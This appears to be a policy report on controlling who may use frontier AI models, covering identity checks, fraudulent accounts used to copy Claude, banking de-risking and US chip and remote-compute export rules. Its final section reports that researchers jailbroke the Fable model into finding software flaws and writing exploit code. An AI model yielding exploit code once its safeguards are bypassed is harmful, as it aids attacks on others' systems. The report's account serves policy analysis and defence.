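The US Department of Homeland Security has tested commercial products for each stage of the photo check, and document checks gave the worst results. The department tested seven products on genuine cards from Maryland and California and on fakes that its investigators helped to supply. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that only one product met the minimum standard for both refusing fakes and accepting genuine cards. Microblink, which made that product, says it wrongly refused 3.15% of genuine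 cards and accepted 0.88% of fakes. Another product refused only 0.6% of genuine cards but accepted 13.8% of fakes. A third product accepted over 10% of fakes but fewer than 3% of genuine cards.

Face matching went better. The department tested 16 products on 1,632 volunteers, and the best wrongly matched just 26 of nearly 8 million pairs of different people, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. But many of these random pairs differed in age, sex or ethnicity, which made them easier to tell apart. When the testers paired demographically similar people, the median product made about 11 times as many false matches. Only seven of the 16 products kept these false matches within acceptable limits, and three products failed to recognise more than half of the genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results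 show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Liveness tests also varied widely in quality.

A user has to pass all these stages in a row, so their errors add up. Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues (2024), in *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification*, measured the whole process. Working with a US government agency, they had 3,991 people across the country try five products on their own phones, and counted how often each product refused someone whose document was genuine:

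| Product (code name) | Genuine users refused | Differences between groups |
|---|---|---|
| Marmot | 10.5% | None found |
| Badger | 14.3% | None found |
| Wombat | 14.6% | Fewer refusals for Asian American and Pacific Islander users |
| Dingo | 15.8% | More refusals for Black users and for users with the darkest skin |
| Hedgehog | 53.1% | None found, but very poor for everyone |

Dingo refused more than 21% of Black participants. "None found" in the table does not rule out a difference between groups. To allow for chance, the researchers counted a difference only if a group's rate was roughly 4.5 to 8 percentage points away from the product's average, depending on the product. A group could therefore face several extra refusals per hundred people without being listed.

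These rates probably overstate how many people would fail permanently. Participants did not learn whether they had passed, so they had no reason to retake a bad photo, while Anthropic gives users several attempts. If each attempt failed independently at random, a product that rejects 10.5% of people on one attempt would reject only about 0.1% three times in a row. But a worn card will fail each time, and so may a face that the software handles badly. Retries therefore help least with failures that mainly affect particular groups.

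### Fraudulent and resold accounts

Document and face checks can stop only people who have to complete them, and most users of AI models don't. Anthropic began asking some Claude users for identity documents in April 2026, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic tests user trust with ID and selfie checks for Claude* called Claude the first major chatbot to do so. The company still asks only in certain cases, such as when someone wants a particular capability or when a routine check flags an account.

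Organisations that Anthropic bars have opened accounts in bulk. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) attributed about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Anthropic accused them of using Claude's answers to train their own models. By September it had named more laboratories and attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba alone, according to Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026). At the peak, more than 3,500 accounts were sending nearly 3 million messages a day, or around 850 each.

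Anthropic made these attributions itself. It says it traced the February accounts through IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, reports from other companies. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not answer CNBC's questions about the accusations, according to *Mii de conturi false, folosite pentru accesarea modelelor Anthropic*, a Romanian report by Adevărul.

These numbers show how easily a large organisation can get accounts without an identity check. They don't show that fraudsters can beat one, because Anthropic hasn't said how many of the accounts ever faced a check. Identity checks should be better at preventing copying on a huge scale than at keeping out a single intruder, provided that the company notices when the same face opens a second account. A laboratory that needs 3,500 accounts would have a much harder time if each required a different live face and a matching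 document, while a criminal who needs one account has to pass only once.

The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that the laboratories targeted Anthropic's generally available models, not the restricted Mythos. Vetting may have kept them away from Mythos, or the public models may have been good enough to copy.

Identity checks are also little use when an account holder resells access. On November 24, 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. The agency attributed this largely to publicly available hacking software, combined with either cheap open models or hosted models accessed through illegal resellers (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). A reseller's customers never have to identify themselves to the AI company, so the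 company has to detect them by their behaviour, such as when an account sends thousands of requests where a normal user would send a few dozen. Jacob Klein, who runs Anthropic's threat intelligence, told CNBC that such fraud is very hard to stop completely but that slowing it down is worth the effort.

### Honest users who fail

After finding the fraudulent accounts in February, Anthropic tightened verification for educational accounts, security-research programmes and startups, the routes fraudsters had exploited most. The students, independent researchers and new companies that use these routes now have more to prove because other people impersonated them.

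Identity checks can keep out people who have no official proof of identity, a group the World Bank has estimated at around 850 million, mostly in sub-Saharan Africa and South Asia. They can also keep out people who have the wrong kind of document. Anthropic does not accept digital identity cards, photocopies or temporary paper documents, so a researcher waiting to replace a lost licence may be unable to use Claude until the new one arrives. She can ask Anthropic to review her case once she has run out of attempts at verification.

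Organisations can have the same problem. Volunteers maintain a lot of important open-source software without setting up a company, so they have no registration number to give. A small business in a country where most firms are informal may not have one either, and a registered firm is harder to verify if its government keeps the register on paper.

The American tests are weak evidence of how often these users fail. They used US documents, and the Homeland Security volunteers took their selfies on an iPhone 14, a Pixel 7 and a Galaxy S22, which were fairly expensive phones when new. A product that recognises a Maryland driving licence may have been trained on very few identity cards from Malawi, and a cheap camera makes any document harder to read. Error rates are probably higher in poorer countries, but AI companies don't appear to publish their own figures.

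### What happened when banks found checking too expensive

Banks have a longer record of keeping out honest customers. A bank must either investigate a risky customer or close the account. If a small charity brings in $1,000 a year and the checks would cost $3,000, the bank saves money by closing the account, even if it thinks the charity is honest. Regulators call it *de-risking* when banks drop whole groups of customers this way.

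Identity checks in banking have affected entire countries. A bank in Samoa that wants to send US dollars abroad usually needs an account with a larger *correspondent bank*, which must check that the Samoan bank screens its customers properly. In *On the global retreat of correspondent banks* (2020), Tara Rice, Goetz von Peter and Codruta Boar of the Bank for International Settlements found that the number of active correspondent banks fell by about 20% between 2011 and 2018, even though the value of payments rose. Banks withdrew more from countries with weak governance and poor controls on illicit money.

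That pattern suggests that banks responded to risk, and low profits would have driven some of them out anyway. But they judged customers by their country, so honest firms lost service along with dishonest ones. Lea Borchert, Ralph De Haas and colleagues studied exporters in emerging Europe whose local banks had lost their correspondent banks because of stricter enforcement against financial crime. The firms exported less, and extra sales at home made up only part of the loss, so their revenue and employment fell.

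Charities had similar trouble with banks. In a 2017 survey for the Charity & Security Network, about two-thirds of US charities that worked abroad reported problems, mostly delays, extra fees and demands for paperwork. About 10% said a bank had refused to open an account for them, and about 6% said a bank had closed one. The Network campaigns on this issue, and the survey can't show how many refusals were mistakes. Around four in ten charities said they had sometimes carried cash when they couldn't send money through a bank, which is more dangerous and harder for investigators to trace.

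AI companies face the same incentive. A $20-a-month subscription won't pay for an employee to spend two hours checking whether a foreign university is genuine, so the company may prefer to refuse anyone whose documents its software can't read. A refused applicant who needs more than the ordinary hosted models can download an open model that nobody monitors, much as the charities used cash.

### Who keeps the documents

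An identity check leaves someone holding sensitive data about each user. Under the privacy policy that Anthropic introduced in July 2026, this can include an image of the document, its number, the user's date of birth, a photo or video, and a *facial geometry template*, a set of measurements that software uses to recognise a face. If facial data is stolen, users can't change their faces as they would a password. NDTV quoted Vineet Kumar, founder of the CyberPeace Foundation, who warned that gathering so much of this data in one place creates new privacy and security risks. In October 2025, the chat service Discord announced that hackers had breached an outside contractor and might have seen photos of about 70,000 users' identity documents.

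Persona stores the documents and selfies for Anthropic. Anthropic can look at them, for example to review an appeal, but says that it does not copy them or train models on them, and that it shares them only when the law requires it. Persona may use the data to improve its fraud prevention. Anthropic decides when Persona must delete everything, but its public explanation gives no time limit. Persona's founder, Rick Song, has said that his company keeps data for at most three years and that OpenAI's limit is one year.

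Song was responding to a dispute that began when researchers from a website called Vmfunc found Persona code exposed online. *Gamers REVOLT over age-verify scheme subjecting users to 'suspicious entity detection'* (2026), an article in the conservative US outlet Blaze Media, reports that they counted 269 separate checks, including some that compared a selfie with pictures of politicians and other public figures, and said the system could report suspicious users to federal authorities. The researchers presented this as what someone goes through to use a chatbot. Song answered that OpenAI does not use Persona's facial watchlists or its tools for identifying politically exposed people.

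Both accounts could be accurate. Persona also sells to banks, which have to screen for foreign officials, so its code would contain such checks whether or not OpenAI had turned them on. The code doesn't prove the researchers' claim about chatbot users. But Song has an interest in the matter, and an ordinary user can't find out which checks a provider has chosen.

A *privacy-preserving credential* would let users prove one fact without revealing other personal details. For example, the industry body CREST could give our penetration tester a digital certificate of her accreditation, signed with a secret number that only CREST has. An app on her phone would use the certificate to produce a mathematical proof that she holds a valid one, and the AI company would check the proof against a number that CREST has published. The company would learn that she is accredited but wouldn't learn her name.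 The app could also give her a code that stays the same whenever she visits that company but differs everywhere else. The company could then ban her if she misused its model, but couldn't combine its records with another company's to track her. In *Personhood credentials* (2024), Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed a version in which an issuer would give each real person a single credential.

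EU countries have until the end of 2026 to offer their citizens digital identity wallets, which are meant to let people reveal only selected facts about themselves. Anthropic does not accept digital IDs, so such a wallet would not help with its checks for now. People with these credentials can still lend or sell their access, and issuers still have to check documents, so people without papers gain nothing. An AI company that never learns a user's name also cannot give it to investigators after an attack. The issuer could keep the name and disclose it only under a court order. Investigators could then still identify the user, but another organisation would have a record of names to protect.

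### What a few months' delay is worth

This screening applies only to models that a company hosts, and open models are not far behind them. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated on December 3, 2026 that the best downloadable model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best public closed models by about three months. He put the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind. Open models lag further in cybersecurity, the field that worries providers most. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October that they were six to seven months behind in that field.

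The length of the delay depends partly on the screening. Klein says Moonshot used Claude without permission in developing Kimi K3, an earlier model in the same line. If he is right, fraudulent accounts helped shorten the delay, and better checks would lengthen it.

AI models can become much more capable within a few months. The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's leading general model in August, never broke into it. September's GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. The institute had turned off the model's safeguards, and the test doesn't show that Astra could evade a capable security team on a live network. But if open models stay six or seven months behind, criminals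 couldn't download an equally capable model until about spring 2027. Defenders could use that time to find and fix flaws, as the firms in Project Glasswing did.

Critics can answer that today's attackers aren't waiting for the newest models. The British agency found that attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses with tools that gave them no new abilities, and that basic security would have stopped nearly all of the attacks. Keeping the newest model behind an identity check does little to prevent such attacks, but it delays honest testers, who have to submit a passport and wait weeks for approval while attackers download adequate tools.

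The critics are probably right about routine attacks, but their argument doesn't cover harder attacks that only the newest models can carry out. For those, the value of the delay depends on how quickly defenders act. Suppose a hospital software supplier needs a month to get approval and another four months to find a flaw, write a patch and get hospitals to install it. If the lag before attackers can download an equivalent model is six and a half months, the supplier finishes six weeks ahead of them. If the lag is three months, attackers have the model two months before the patch is in place.

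## How do governments restrict who may use AI chips and cloud computing?

AI companies can't screen people who download an open model. But training or running a capable model takes specialised chips, and most of the best ones depend on US technology, so the US government can restrict who gets them. Its first rules, in 2022, depended mainly on where a chip was going. Chinese companies could still buy through subsidiaries elsewhere, so in 2023 the government added a test of who owned the buyer. Chinese companies could also rent chips, and since November 2026 the government has restricted who may use a chip over the internet.

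### From destination to ownership

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses dual-use exports, issued the first of these rules on October 7, 2022. It required exporters to get a licence to send China any chip above a certain performance level. The US had previously aimed to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Expansive New Rules Targeting China* (2022) quotes Jake Sullivan, then the national security adviser, as saying the US now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible".

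Nvidia then designed chips that fell just below the limit. BIS responded with tighter limits, which took effect on November 17, 2023. According to Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules Modifying And Reinforcing The Restrictions* (2023), exporters would also need a licence to supply a company anywhere in the world, including a foreign subsidiary, if it or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. The 22 embargoed countries include China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

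The ultimate parent is the company at the top of a chain of ownership. If a Shanghai company owns a Singapore company that owns a Malaysian one, the Malaysian company's ultimate parent is in Shanghai. Unlike the Entity List, this test applies to every company from these countries, even those under no suspicion, so a Shanghai firm that makes medical scanners needs the same licence as a military contractor. The parent's nationality is a proxy criterion for the risk that the chips will end up helping a hostile government.

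BIS had advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over a network was not an export, because the customer receives no goods, software or technology (Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026)). A Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could therefore rent one in Malaysia. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand suddenly joined the top importers of advanced AI chips while demand in China collapsed. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a January 2025 podcast, the chip analyst Dylan Patel estimated that Malaysia would add about three gigawatts of data centres over a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He thought some of that capacity served Microsoft and other US firms, but a lot was for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok,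 and other Chinese companies.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, in its last week, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world. It sorted countries into three groups:

- *Eighteen allies*, such as Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom, could get chips without a licence.
- *Embargoed countries* and Macau would get almost none.
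- *Everyone else*, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates, faced a cap on the total computing power that each country could import.

BIS measures computing power as total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. Nvidia's H100 and H200 each do about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 15,800. Small buyers outside the embargoed countries could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, or about 1,700 of these chips.

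Companies in the middle group could escape the national cap by gaining trusted status for their data centres. A *national validated end user* could build data centres in one country, up to a set size. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) calculated that a single company with this status could get more than six times the computing power otherwise allowed for its whole country. A *universal validated end user*, from the US or an allied country, could build almost anywhere under one approval, but had to keep at least 75% of its advanced chips in the US and allied countries (Mondaq, *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking*, 2025). Both had to meet security and reporting requirements. The rule would also have controlled the weights of the most advanced closed models.

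Chip makers opposed the rule. John Neuffer, head of the Semiconductor Industry Association, complained in Mobile World Live's *SIA chief slates latest US AI chip curbs* that officials had rushed it out without meaningful input from industry, and that it would hand "strategic markets to our competitors". The Trump administration announced in May 2025, days before companies had to comply, that it would not enforce the rule.

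BIS kept the 2023 rules, though, and warned companies that supplying chips to a data centre that would train models for Chinese companies was now a red flag for military use. It added that a foreign company that trained such a model could end up on the Entity List "even where no violation of the EAR [the export regulations] occurs". The administration also kept asking for much of what the abandoned rule would have required. Morgan Lewis' *Key US export controls considerations for global data center projects* (2026) found that it was attaching similar security and customer-screening conditions to individual deals, including sales to the Middle East.

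### Selling H200 chips to China

In December 2025 President Trump decided to let Nvidia sell China the H200, a powerful chip but no longer its best. Until then, BIS had presumed that it would refuse licences for such sales. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect in January, replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips up to roughly the level of the H200 or AMD's MI325X, provided the exporter first meets a long list of conditions.

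The exporter has to show that sales to China won't delay any US customer's order or use up factory capacity that US customers need. For each product, it also may not send China more than half the computing power it has shipped to customers in the United States since the product's launch. If Nvidia had shipped 800,000 H200s to US customers when it applied, it could send China up to 400,000. The cap limits China's share, but the number of chips China can get rises with US sales.

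Other conditions concern who will use the chips. The exporter must confirm that they are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, and that no listed or military party will get remote access. It must also send BIS a description of the buyer's know-your-customer procedures and physical security. If the buyer will rent the chips out, the exporter must list the intended remote users that are located, or have an ultimate parent, in China, Russia, Iran or five other places. For a Chinese data centre, that list would include almost all its customers. The buyer needs BIS's agreement to pass model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the application.

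Finally, an independent laboratory in the United States must test a sample from every shipment. The laboratory can't have a Chinese parent company or a financial stake in the sale, and BIS can disqualify it at any time. But it tests only whether the chips perform as the exporter described, which is easier to verify than the buyer's KYC procedures or its list of users. No independent body has to check those. BIS says it will routinely confirm relevant parts of what exporters certify, by whatever methods it thinks appropriate. It expected the rule to add 100 applications a year and 28.3 hours of paperwork in total, or about 17 minutes per application, which seems too little time for a serious investigation of anyone's customers.

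The administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, according to congressional data reported in Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed*.

### Renting chips outside China

By then it was unclear which rules still applied to chips outside China. The Diffusion Rule had rewritten the 2023 licence requirements, so an exporter could argue that when BIS stopped enforcing the new version, the old test based on a buyer's ultimate parent company had lapsed too. On May 31, 2026, BIS (2026) rejected that argument, saying exporters still needed licences to supply Chinese-owned subsidiaries anywhere. It added that "bona fide" data centre operators could keep using chips they already had until further notice, but did not define "bona fide" (Holland & Knight, 2026).

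The guidance covered buying chips, and BIS later restricted renting computing power with a rule released on November 16, 2026, which took effect three days later and repealed the Diffusion Rule. Unusually, the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule. BIS says that large amounts of rented computing power could speed up the development of weapons of mass destruction, support cyberattacks on critical infrastructure and upset military balances (Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026)).

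A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that it knows will provide more than 12 million TPP to or for companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or an embargoed country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this to about 750 H100 or H200 chips, less than half of what the Diffusion Rule let a small buyer import each year. Separate sites count together if they work as a single pool. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes BIS as adding up the access of all the covered companies at a site, while other law firms refer to access for a single company, so a cautious operator would use the combined total.

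Operators need licences too, even for chips that arrived years ago, because BIS treats a change from a permitted use to a restricted one as a new transfer of the chip. A data centre that was already supplying Chinese companies above the threshold has 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence or stop.

Suppliers must collect information about the data centre's own KYC checks and keep records of it. To answer them, an operator has to find out:

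- whether anyone in an embargoed country or Macau directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer, and where the ultimate parent has its headquarters;
- whether a customer from elsewhere is training models for a covered company or supplying models to one;
- whether the site shares work with other data centres;
- whether any of this has changed since the chips arrived.

If the operator can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use, and the supplier must resolve the doubt before shipping. This puts pressure on operators that US inspectors can't reach, because those that refuse to answer may get no more chips. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not give operators the right to ask customers about those customers' own clients.

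Intended use has little effect on whether the rule requires a licence. Its one clear exemption is for computing power that serves only a "commercial recommender system", such as software that suggests products in an online shop. The supplier must still report the arrangement to BIS. A Chinese hospital group that rents 1,000 chips, for example, needs a licence, although BIS can consider the purpose when it decides whether to grant one.

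BIS also claims that part of this was already illegal under the 2023 rule, which covered chips "for an entity" with a Chinese parent. It now says the rule always included chips in a data centre where such a company rented more than half the computing power, and it tells companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Many companies had good reason to think this was legal, given the advice of 2009 and 2014. WilmerHale also questions whether BIS has legal authority to regulate the renting of computing power at all.

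### A Malaysian data centre with a Shanghai parent behind its tenant

Suppose a Malaysian company runs a data centre with 4,000 H200 chips, and a tenant registered in Singapore wants to rent 1,000 of them. The Singapore company register lists a holding company as the tenant's only shareholder, and a firm in Shanghai owns that holding company.

An operator that stopped at the tenant's registration would see a Singapore customer in a Malaysian building. Once it follows the chain to Shanghai, it has to count the chips. A thousand H200s come to about 15.8 million TPP, so the operator needs a licence before the tenant logs in. It could rent out 757 without one, provided that no other covered company used the site or a linked one. The answer changes with the arrangement:

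| Arrangement | US licence |
|---|---|
| The tenant buys its own H200s for the Malaysian site | Required; BIS presumes refusal |
| The operator rents the tenant 700 of its existing chips | Not required, if no other use counts towards the threshold |
| The operator rents the tenant 1,000 | Required; BIS decides case by case |
| An independent Singapore company rents 1,000 to train a model for the Shanghai firm | Required; BIS decides case by case |
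| The Shanghai firm buys H200s for a data centre in China | Required; BIS decides case by case if the January conditions are met |

The Shanghai firm therefore has a better chance of getting H200s delivered to China than to its subsidiary in Malaysia, even though BIS has long had trouble arranging inspections in China. BIS does not explain the difference in the text of the January rule.

If the Shanghai firm held only 40% of the tenant but chose its board, another company might count as the ultimate parent. The operator would still have to tell its supplier that the Shanghai firm controls the tenant. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) suggests that BIS means to treat control like ownership.

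The operator will need a licence for its next order of chips, whoever its tenants are. The November rule requires one for shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers likely places for diversion. Recipients with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the supplier sends BIS monthly reports naming the parties, products and quantities (National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026)). An American cloud company in Malaysia could therefore expand more easily than a Malaysian competitor. Malaysia itself has required a permit to re-export US AI chips since July 2025, and its trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

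### Measures still waiting

The November rule appears to leave out data centres inside the United States, since a chip that stays there is never exported. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have covered them. US cloud companies would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and their beneficial owners, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report any foreign customer that trained a large model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The proposal resembled Egan and Heim's scheme but covered all foreign customers rather than a handful of the largest. Commerce took comments until April 2024 and does not appear to have issued a final version. President Trump revoked one of the two executive orders behind the proposal in January 2025.

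The Remote Access Security Act would settle doubts about BIS's authority over renting by making that authority explicit. Its sponsor, Representative Michael Lawler, argued that without it China can "access our tech through the cloud" (ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026)). The House passed it 369 to 22, but it has not become law. If the Senate doesn't act before the new Congress meets in January 2027, supporters will have to reintroduce the bill.

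The Affiliates Rule, BIS's 50% ownership test for the Entity List, is still suspended, though Crowell & Moring note that BIS can reinstate it without further notice. The rule would matter most for companies that the chip rules don't cover, such as a Turkish distributor owned by a Dubai firm on the Entity List, because the chip rules' ultimate-parent test already covers Chinese subsidiaries seeking advanced chips.

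Under the trade truce that paused the Affiliates Rule, China suspended controls that look much like the American ones. Chinese exporters of dual-use goods already had to submit documents from the end user about the intended use, and the end user may not change that use or pass the goods on without permission. In October 2025 China's commerce ministry announced that it would also require licenses for some foreign-made goods containing small amounts of Chinese rare earths, metals used in magnets and chipmaking equipment. It would generally refuse licenses for companies at least half owned by listed parties, and would decide case by case when the goods were for making advanced chips or developing AI with potential military uses. On paper, the case-by-case test depends on what the recipient is developing, whereas the US chip rules depend mainly on where its parent company is based.

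### Evasion and the arguments over cost

The boom in Southeast Asia is the best evidence of how the early rules worked. They made it much harder for Chinese companies to own the best chips at home, but much of the computing apparently moved to nearby countries. Most of this offshore computing was probably legal, or at least companies thought it was.

Some chips may also have gone to China illegally. In March 2026, US prosecutors charged three people associated with Super Micro Computer, a Californian server maker, in a smuggling case. Since 2024, investigators have examined whether Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, diverted its Nvidia chips to China. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but the Commerce Department did not add Megaspeed to the Entity List until November 23, 2026, after a scandal over ties between Nvidia's chief executive and a former Megaspeed executive. Trump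 suggested the commerce secretary may have held back to protect relations with China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

The case also shows that a search for the parent company can miss lenders. According to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026), a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese company Alibaba lent money to Megaspeed in 2024, and Megaspeed's Malaysian unit pledged its entire business as security. A lender with that much security can have a great deal of influence without owning any shares. The Commerce Department listed the Alibaba subsidiary too. Alibaba says the subsidiary never diverted any chips and that it will challenge the listing.

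The November rule allows new kinds of evasion. A Chinese company could rent 700 chips from each of ten unconnected operators without any operator crossing the threshold. Training one model across ten separate sites would be slow and awkward, but the arrangement would work quite well for a company that only wanted to run a finished model for its customers. A Chinese company could also rent through an intermediary that lies about whom it works for, and the operator would need some reason to doubt the intermediary.

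Chip makers mainly argue that restrictions send customers to foreign competitors, which is plausible and consistent with the administration's decision on the H200. Supporters of tighter rules answer that sales to China help its military and narrow the US lead. The two 2026 rules look inconsistent, because the government approved nearly 900,000 chips for Chinese companies and then required a licence to rent about 750 to them abroad, even though a rented chip is easier to cut off than one the customer owns. The rules make more sense for chips newer than the H200, which Chinese companies could not lawfully buy but could use in Malaysia. Whether the November rule keeps those chips from them will depend largely on how many licences BIS grants.

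## What happened when the US government decided who could use particular models?

The chip rules restrict the equipment for training and running models. In 2026 the US government also began restricting who could use particular models, starting with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had given that model to selected defenders through Project Glasswing.

By late April about 50 organisations had access to Mythos, and Anthropic wanted to add roughly 70 more, but the White House objected. According to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*, officials worried about misuse and doubted that Anthropic had enough computing power to serve 120 organisations without slowing the model for government users such as the National Security Agency. In Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson denied that computing power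 was a constraint. The worry about misuse had some basis, because a few unauthorised people from a private online forum had got into Mythos on the day Anthropic announced it.

Officials wanted fewer users and wanted the government's own needs to come first. Neither concern seems to have depended on who the 70 companies were. Anthropic nevertheless announced a larger expansion on June 2, to about 200 organisations.

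### Executive Order 14409

On the same day, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Its text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework with three main steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the NSA decides, using a classified test of the model's hacking abilities.
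2. If the model counts, the government can use it for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners that get early access.

The early access was meant to help defenders. The order also directed the government's cybersecurity agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including frontier models where appropriate.

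Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* notes that the order contains no criteria for choosing trusted partners. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a company the government turned down could not use it to sue.

The administration presented all this as voluntary. Under one clause, the framework cannot be read as authorizing a mandatory licensing system. Just Security argues that the president could not have created one by this order anyway, because that would have required a statute. But the clause limits only the framework, and the order leaves agencies' existing powers under other laws untouched. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used one of those powers.

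### The directive of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 9. Like the later 5.2 versions, they were the same model with different safeguards. Fable was open to the public, and Mythos went only to a few Glasswing partners. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, notes that the US and British governments had reviewed Fable before its release.

On Friday, June 12, at 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. Under its main demand, quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026), Anthropic now needed a licence to export either model to any country or provide it to any "foreign person", wherever that person was. Lutnick did not explain why.

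The directive was an "is informed" letter, the instrument that had stopped some of Nvidia's chip sales in 2022. It also covered deemed exports, which are releases of controlled technology to foreign persons inside the United States. A foreign person is, broadly, anyone who is not a US citizen or permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States. The directive therefore applied to a bank in Toronto, a French nurse working in Ohio on a temporary visa, and Anthropic's own foreign researchers in California, while Americans in the United States could legally keep using both models.

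In practice, Anthropic shut down both models for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Most of its users had never shown it an identity document, and many of the documents it accepts, such as an ordinary US driving licence, don't prove citizenship. Anthropic also sells to businesses that build Claude into their own products, and it may know nothing about the people who use those products. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), the company had about 90 minutes to comply.

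### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick cited two legal powers. One lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls it unprecedented to use these powers against every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

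The harder legal problem is that a user of a hosted model receives only the model's replies, not the model itself. The Commerce Department's old advice on remote computing counted against calling such access an export. The House had passed the Remote Access Security Act in January partly because of doubts about the department's authority.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers how the government might respond. The government could argue that giving someone access to a model amounts to giving them the model, because they can use its answers to train a copy. Anthropic itself had accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. But the deemed-export rule exempts object code, the version of a program that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from it. If the possibility of recovering source code doesn't make sharing object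 code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of copying a model should make giving access to it one.

In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) suggests a better argument for the government. Export law covers information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and a model's answer might qualify, for example if it contained working attack code. On this theory, the government could control dangerous answers, but to justify a ban on all foreign use, it would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not stop those answers.

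The controls ended before any court had decided whether using a model is an export. Legion LegalTech, a Fable customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23, arguing among other things that the department had exceeded its powers. The department withdrew the controls a week later. Its November rule on rented computing power doesn't settle the question either, because it concerns chips.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

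The government acted after researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a way around Fable's safeguards (a jailbreak). In Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an administration official said the government had asked Anthropic to pause the release and turned to export controls when that failed. The official added that the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own systems, perhaps within weeks. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak had made a "cyber weapon" operable and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

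Anthropic described something much smaller. It said the Amazon researchers had got Fable to identify a number of software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The company then gave the same tasks to other models. Several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot, found the same flaws. Anthropic tried at least eight models on the exploit, and all of them produced the same demonstration. If that is right, the directive did not keep this particular ability from China, which already had it.

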